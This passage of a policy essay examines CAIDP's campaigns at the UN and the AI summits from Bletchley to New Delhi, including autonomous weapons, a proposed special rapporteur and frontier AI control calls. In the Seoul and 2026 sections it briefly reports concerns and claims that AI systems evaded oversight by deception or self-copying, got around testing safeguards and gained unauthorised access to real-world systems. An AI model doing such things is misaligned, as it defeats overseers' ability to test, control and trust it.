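The campaign against autonomous weapons is older and much larger than CAIDP. The Holy See called for a ban in 2014, and since 2016 a group of government experts has had the task of discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. CAIDP wants a binding treaty that would ban weapons that can kill without human control, keep people responsible for any use of lethal force and forbid AI autonomy in weapons of mass destruction. It also asked the Convention's parties to classify "loitering" AI missile systems,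 which wait over an area for a target, as weapons of mass destruction. Few governments are likely to agree, because that term normally means nuclear, chemical and biological arms. In 2023, 164 states supported a UN resolution on the "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons, and CAIDP counts only five opponents of a 2025 resolution to widen the talks. Both votes were lopsided, but they were for reports and further discussion. Guterres wanted a treaty by 2026, and in November of that year Hickok and colleagues said the experts were still moving towards one.

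### The first Global Dialogue

Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first full Global Dialogue. The Scientific Panel released a preliminary report there. According to Hickok and colleagues, it presented evidence of human rights violations, increased harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for building AI capacity, a global fund for AI and an initiative to make AI's environmental impact more transparent. The network and the fund were on the Advisory Body's 2024 list.

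None of these initiatives prohibits any AI practice. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) had asked the Dialogue to recommend which practices governments should prohibit, starting with those that breach international human rights law. The format made this difficult because speakers in each thematic session proposed ideas for the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, to consider in a summary. A summary can record a proposal without committing any government to it.

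Volker Türk, Bachelet's successor as High Commissioner, opened the session on human rights. He compared AI with medicines, which companies must test for years before selling, and called regulation guided by human rights "the most obvious solution". According to the transcript in the UN's *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, he also said human oversight should involve an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to alter or stop a system. This is more specific than the termination obligation in the Universal Guidelines.

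Two months later, Türk was still asking governments to agree on red lines. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that governments should also set up independent verification of AI safety, and that he would write to AI companies himself, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, after Guterres leaves office.

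### The case for a special rapporteur

Before it asked for a new expert, CAIDP tried to use an existing procedure. In its December 2022 statement to the High Commissioner, it asked that states report on AI under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and assess AI's effect on each of eleven articles. Some of the connections it drew are direct. It linked freedom of movement to cameras that identify and track people in public, and it argued under the right to liberty that a statistical prediction alone is not enough to make someone a suspect. Other connections are strained. CAIDP applied Article 1, which protects the self-determination of peoples, to software that nudges individuals, and Article 10, which covers the humane treatment of people in detention, to dignity in general.

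A more serious limit of reporting under the Covenant is that only its parties have to do it. China, Rotenberg's main example of social scoring, signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. A special rapporteur can take up abuses in any UN member state, whatever treaties it has joined, which may be the best argument for the post.

In *The Imperative for a UN Special Rapporteur on AI and Human Rights* (2024), Rotenberg credited the UN with laying a foundation through the UNESCO Recommendation and the Advisory Body. He argued that a rapporteur would complement this work and bring the "agility, authority, and competence" to deal with new problems.

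CAIDP made the argument more fully in February 2025, in a submission on online violence against women that Rotenberg signed with Merve Hickok, CAIDP's president, and others. They argued that AI, as a general-purpose technology, affects many rights at once, so the UN needs one "horizontal" mandate that covers them all. They wanted the mandate to be flexible because some of the risks are still unknown. They also pointed out that rapporteurs' findings feed into the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine one another's human rights records. A finding about AI could therefore come up again when a country is reviewed.

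A rapporteur works mostly by asking questions in public. If a police force uses facial recognition to identify people at protests, the protesters can complain to the rapporteur, who can write to the government for an explanation and later publish both the letter and any reply. If the government agrees to a visit, the rapporteur can interview officials and victims there, then report to the Human Rights Council. The rapporteur can also write to companies. The Scientific Panel does none of this, because its job is to review research.

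But a rapporteur cannot order the police to switch the system off, demand documents or fine a company, and a government can refuse a visit or ignore a letter. CAIDP's submission says a rapporteur would "hold actors accountable". A rapporteur could do this only through embarrassing publicity, which works best on governments and firms that care about their reputation.

### Overlap, money and the search for a sponsor

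Several UN experts already do part of this job. The special rapporteur on freedom of expression published a long report on AI in 2018, which CAIDP cites. Irene Khan, who later held the post, presented another to the Council in June 2026, according to GICJ (2026), a Geneva human rights group. As rapporteur on racism, Ashwini K.P. examined AI in *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2024). The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) explains what states and companies should check when they buy and use AI systems. Türk's office has told states to keep checking AI systems for human rights risks throughout their use, especially in areas such as policing, welfare and migration, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

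CAIDP can fairly reply that these experts have other work. A rapporteur on racism may devote one report to AI and then turn to another subject, while a dedicated rapporteur could follow the same companies and systems for years and learn enough about the technology to question them. Yet the overlap weakens the claim that the UN has no one who can investigate. In the example of the protesters, the experts on expression, privacy and peaceful assembly could all write to the government today, and they often sign such letters jointly. The UN does lack continuity and technical expertise, but it could supply some of both by giving the existing experts a shared technical staff.

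Any of these options would need money. Special rapporteurs receive no salary, but they depend on UN staff for research and on UN funds for travel. ISHR's *Ensuring Safe Meaningful and Inclusive Civil Society Participation* (2026), a February letter about the Council's work, referred to "growing budgetary and time constraints". That October, Velez's *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (2026) described a UN in the middle of a major restructuring. A new rapporteur would compete with existing ones for the same staff. CAIDP has said that it made its proposal "mindful" of limited resources, but that statement does not show which costs it would cut or who would pay.

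The campaign's most immediate problem is that no state appears to have proposed the mandate, though there have been opportunities. In February 2024 the Council's president asked three ambassadors to lead discussions on AI and the digital divide. In their paper, The Gambia, Luxembourg and the Republic of Korea's *Human Rights* (2024), they asked what the Council could do to promote an approach to AI based on human rights. The following year Rotenberg's phrase about agility, authority and competence appeared in ASEF's *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a background note for a seminar of Asian and European countries. The note mentions that the post "has also been proposed" but does not attribute the idea to any government.

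A better opportunity came in the autumn of 2026, when the Council held a session focused on AI. On 6 October it adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, writes in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* that this was the Council's first detailed resolution on AI alone. The resolution calls on states to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to address harm from AI systems. Its preamble refers to the work of the Council's existing experts, but the resolution does not appear to have created a new expert post. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

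CAIDP says it has sent several letters urging the Council's leadership to establish the post. The president plays a large part in choosing who fills a mandate, but the leadership cannot create one by itself. The Council does that by resolution, and a government has to propose the draft. CAIDP would do better to write to the thirteen states, from four of the UN's regional groups, that sponsored resolution 63/15.

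## The AI summits from Bletchley Park onwards

The host of an AI summit chooses whom to invite, whereas every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It addressed the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

### What Hickok and Rotenberg asked for

Shortly before the summit, Hickok and Rotenberg published the article *The UK AI Summit* with the Council on Foreign Relations. They asked Sunak to include civil society, to keep fairness on the agenda alongside safety, and to make human rights and democratic values central to any international rules.

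They complained that the government's first announcement quoted only technology executives and that its plans seemed to sideline academics and civil society. They thought Britain should copy the United States, where the Biden administration had met the same executives but had also quickly consulted civil society and labour leaders.

They agreed with Sunak that reducing risk was a top priority. But they worried that in a rush to address existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, governments would ignore how AI was already affecting decisions about housing, credit, employment, education and criminal justice. On fairness, they wanted bias, equity and accountability on the agenda too.

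One of two less familiar arguments in the section on human rights is against making people identify themselves before they can use an AI system. Countries that emphasised safety and security were introducing such rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, favoured them while opposing regulation of their own AI services. Altman also led a company that wanted to build a global biometric database from eye scans. Hickok and Rotenberg objected that users would hand over personal data while the AI systems stayed unregulated. They preferred privacy-enhancing technologies, which reduce or eliminate the collection of personal data. They did not explain how else a company might trace someone who had used its model to plan an attack.

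The question has since arisen again in child protection. According to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. The act would allow children under 13 to use AI companions and chatbots only through parental controls, and would require app stores to support certified age checks that meet privacy standards. Whether these checks conflict with the 2023 argument depends on whether a service learns only a user's age or also the user's identity.

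Hickok and Rotenberg's second argument was that Britain, having endorsed the UNESCO Recommendation, should put its provisions on social scoring and mass surveillance into domestic law. They also wanted limits on predictive policing, emotion detection and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical features. This was their most practical request, since Sunak's government could have proposed a bill without waiting for any other country. But it conflicted with the government's "light touch" approach to AI.

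### Who came to Bletchley, and what they agreed

The UK government (2023) said it would invite a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) that Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, cited the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting.

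The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from industry. Many of the 46 are universities or research institutes, but the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which study the harms of existing systems, also attended. UNESCO and the Council of Europe were there too. CAIDP, Amnesty International and the trade unions are not on the list.

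More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty and the main British and American union federations, told Sunak in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the people AI affects most. Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes them calling it a "closed door event". Twelve organisations and individuals who attended made a similar complaint in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), writing that they could not speak for all the communities AI affects.

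Fairness received more attention in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The participants recognised significant risks in daily life, including in housing, employment, education and justice, four of the five areas that Hickok and Rotenberg had named. They also agreed that human rights, fairness, bias and privacy needed to be addressed. But the programme of work at the end deals with frontier risk. The Declaration prohibits nothing, and it does not mention democracy or the rule of law, perhaps because China was one of the 28 countries that agreed to it, along with the European Union. New Zealand was invited to the summit but did not join the Declaration until October 2024.

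Some of the ideas discussed at Bletchley were close to CAIDP's own. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants considered whether developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and whether AI in critical infrastructure needed an infallible off-switch. The Universal Guidelines contain similar obligations on assessment and termination. Participants left both ideas for later meetings but agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Several governments and companies also agreed that governments should test new models before release.

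CAIDP does not appear to have published an assessment of the Declaration. Its list of statements, which is incomplete, includes none addressed to the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summits.

### Seoul and the safety institutes

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They dropped "Safety" from its name and made innovation and inclusivity equal priorities alongside safety. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Both are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministers' statement.

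The leaders, who did not include China's, promised to promote human rights, as at Bletchley. They also promised to promote democratic values and the rule of law, which the Bletchley Declaration had not mentioned. A host may not be able to get both China's signature and a commitment to democracy in the same text.

The ministers were more specific about severe risks. They were concerned about models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work out, before the next summit, the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards.

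Rotenberg and CAIDP do not appear to have commented on the Seoul summit, but CAIDP responded to one of its results. Leaders there had called for cooperation among AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. On 21 November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco. CAIDP's statement to the network is dated the next day.

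The best guide to that statement is a footnote in CAIDP's February 2025 submission to the UN. CAIDP cited it there, with two other CAIDP statements, to support its point that no clear legal barriers stop AI systems from violating civil and human rights. CAIDP then called for bans on systems without scientific validity, naming emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The footnote shows that the statement dealt with red lines, but not which ones CAIDP proposed to the institutes. The institutes call themselves technical organisations, so, like the UN's Scientific Panel, they could supply evidence for a ban but not impose one.

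The Center for AI Policy, a separate organisation despite its similar name, gave the network nearly the opposite advice. In *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes*, it urged the members to "reclaim safety" as the focus of international talks. Safety had been the whole agenda at Bletchley and one of three themes in Seoul, and it was about to become one of five in Paris.

### Paris

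The third summit, which France called the AI Action Summit, took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, "action" largely meant adopting AI. More than 1,000 people attended, and France announced over €109 billion in investment commitments. When President Emmanuel Macron described a European model of AI, he emphasised intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. CSIS noted that he chose these over fundamental rights and safety.

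Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They agreed to launch a platform for public interest AI, pay more attention to environmental effects and set up observatories to study jobs. The United States and Britain refused to sign. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against "excessive regulation", as DW reported.

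An opening note limits the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. The summits were therefore a poor place to seek the ban on autonomous weapons that CAIDP wants.

Campaigners on both sides of the argument about priorities were unhappy. The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* criticised a shift towards deregulation. Neither Rotenberg nor CAIDP seems to have issued a statement on the outcome.

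### New Delhi

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) wrote about the American delegation to the fourth summit, India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026, where Hickok was due to speak. In *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on 'Domination'*, they expected the delegation to promote the "American stack", a package of American chips, networks and AI models, and to treat allies "as customers rather than partners". They cited the decision to leave UNESCO and the White House's attempt to override state AI laws. They had held up the United States as an example to Britain in 2023, but now wrote that no country had reversed its AI strategy more sharply in five years of the CAIDP Index.

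At the New Delhi summit, the American delegation tried to sell American AI technology abroad, promoting new ways to finance exports and a technology corps to help other countries use it, according to Brookings. The United States also signed the summit's main text, the New Delhi Declaration, after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Britain, China, Iran and Russia signed too, MeriTalk reported.

The text contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments, according to Malay Mail (2026), which counted 86 countries and two international organisations among the first signatories. The total later reached 92, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock*. The Times of India's *86 nations back India's 'AI for All' push* noted that Pakistan and Taiwan were not on the original list, though that does not show that either declined to sign.

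Hickok and Rotenberg were kinder to the hosts and saw the summit's theme as a sign of growing consensus that AI policy must respect human rights and democratic governance. The Declaration's seven pillars cover topics such as access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills, but none has human rights in its title. In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026), a senior director said AI systems in India were powering "authoritarian practices". CAIDP's own 2026 Index put India in its second-lowest tier.

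### Should summits concentrate on severe risks?

The argument for a small summit on frontier models is that a few companies in a few countries build them, so a meeting of those companies and their governments can settle practical matters such as who tests a model before release. Bletchley produced an agreement of that kind. CSIS observed that the much larger attendance in Paris made consensus harder. The New Delhi text had the most signatories and committed them to almost nothing. Another argument is that the potential harm is so severe that governments must act before it happens.

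On the other side, 28 countries are a small share of the world, and people everywhere else will live with the same models. Inviting 40 industry bodies also gives companies a say in the rules that will govern them. A test for dangerous capabilities, like a compute threshold, would miss a system such as the Dutch benefits algorithm. The *Communique* argued that experts need to examine AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory. It also said that enforcing the law against today's harms would build the institutions needed for later ones.

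That last argument is only partly convincing. Mandatory independent testing and penalties for violations would help with both kinds of risk. But a regulator that is good at finding bias in lending may not know how to test whether a model can break into a computer network, so governments would still need specialists in severe risks. The two sides disagree most about whether ministers who spend a summit on one kind of risk will neglect the other.

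### The argument after the incidents of 2026

The 2023 open letter described existential risks as remote and speculative. By September 2026 some of the dangers behind that worry had become practical problems. In the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders and ministers from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Von der Leyen said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how to support their efforts to "pace the frontier", or manage the speed of development, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Loss of control is no longer only a hypothetical concern, though none of this proves that AI will destroy humanity.

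The signatories of the frontier AI control call that the Dutch government published on 22 September want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. They include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore, so an effort focused on severe risks need not be limited to a few rich countries. But the countries that matter most are harder to recruit. The United States and China had not signed when the call was published, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

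CAIDP does not appear to have responded to the call. Its demand for testing before release resembles the assessment obligation in the Universal Guidelines, but that does not show what CAIDP thinks of the whole text. The call asks for AI to comply with international law but does not mention human rights, fairness or discrimination. On that document alone, the fear Hickok and Rotenberg expressed in 2023 looks justified.

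It fits the wider debate less well, because concern about frontier models did not stop governments or voters from acting on present harms. For the month of the call, Buza and Yönt Gökcen also recorded the EU's proposal on children and chatbots, an Italian decree on liability under the AI Act and a €403 million Irish fine against Google over location data. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) describes how winning candidates in that November's American elections campaigned on data centres, AI accountability and the power of technology companies.

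A narrower version of the worry still holds. Children, energy use and corporate power attract politicians' attention, while none of the main developments in Buza and Yönt Gökcen's overview concerns algorithms that decide who gets a home or a loan. Existential risk is a poor explanation for the summits' neglect of fairness, because safety lost ground too. *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (Sinha, 2026) traces a turn from safety and regulation towards innovation that began in Paris and reached its "logical conclusion" in India. Investment and the sale of AI took much of the attention that safety and fairness had been competing for.
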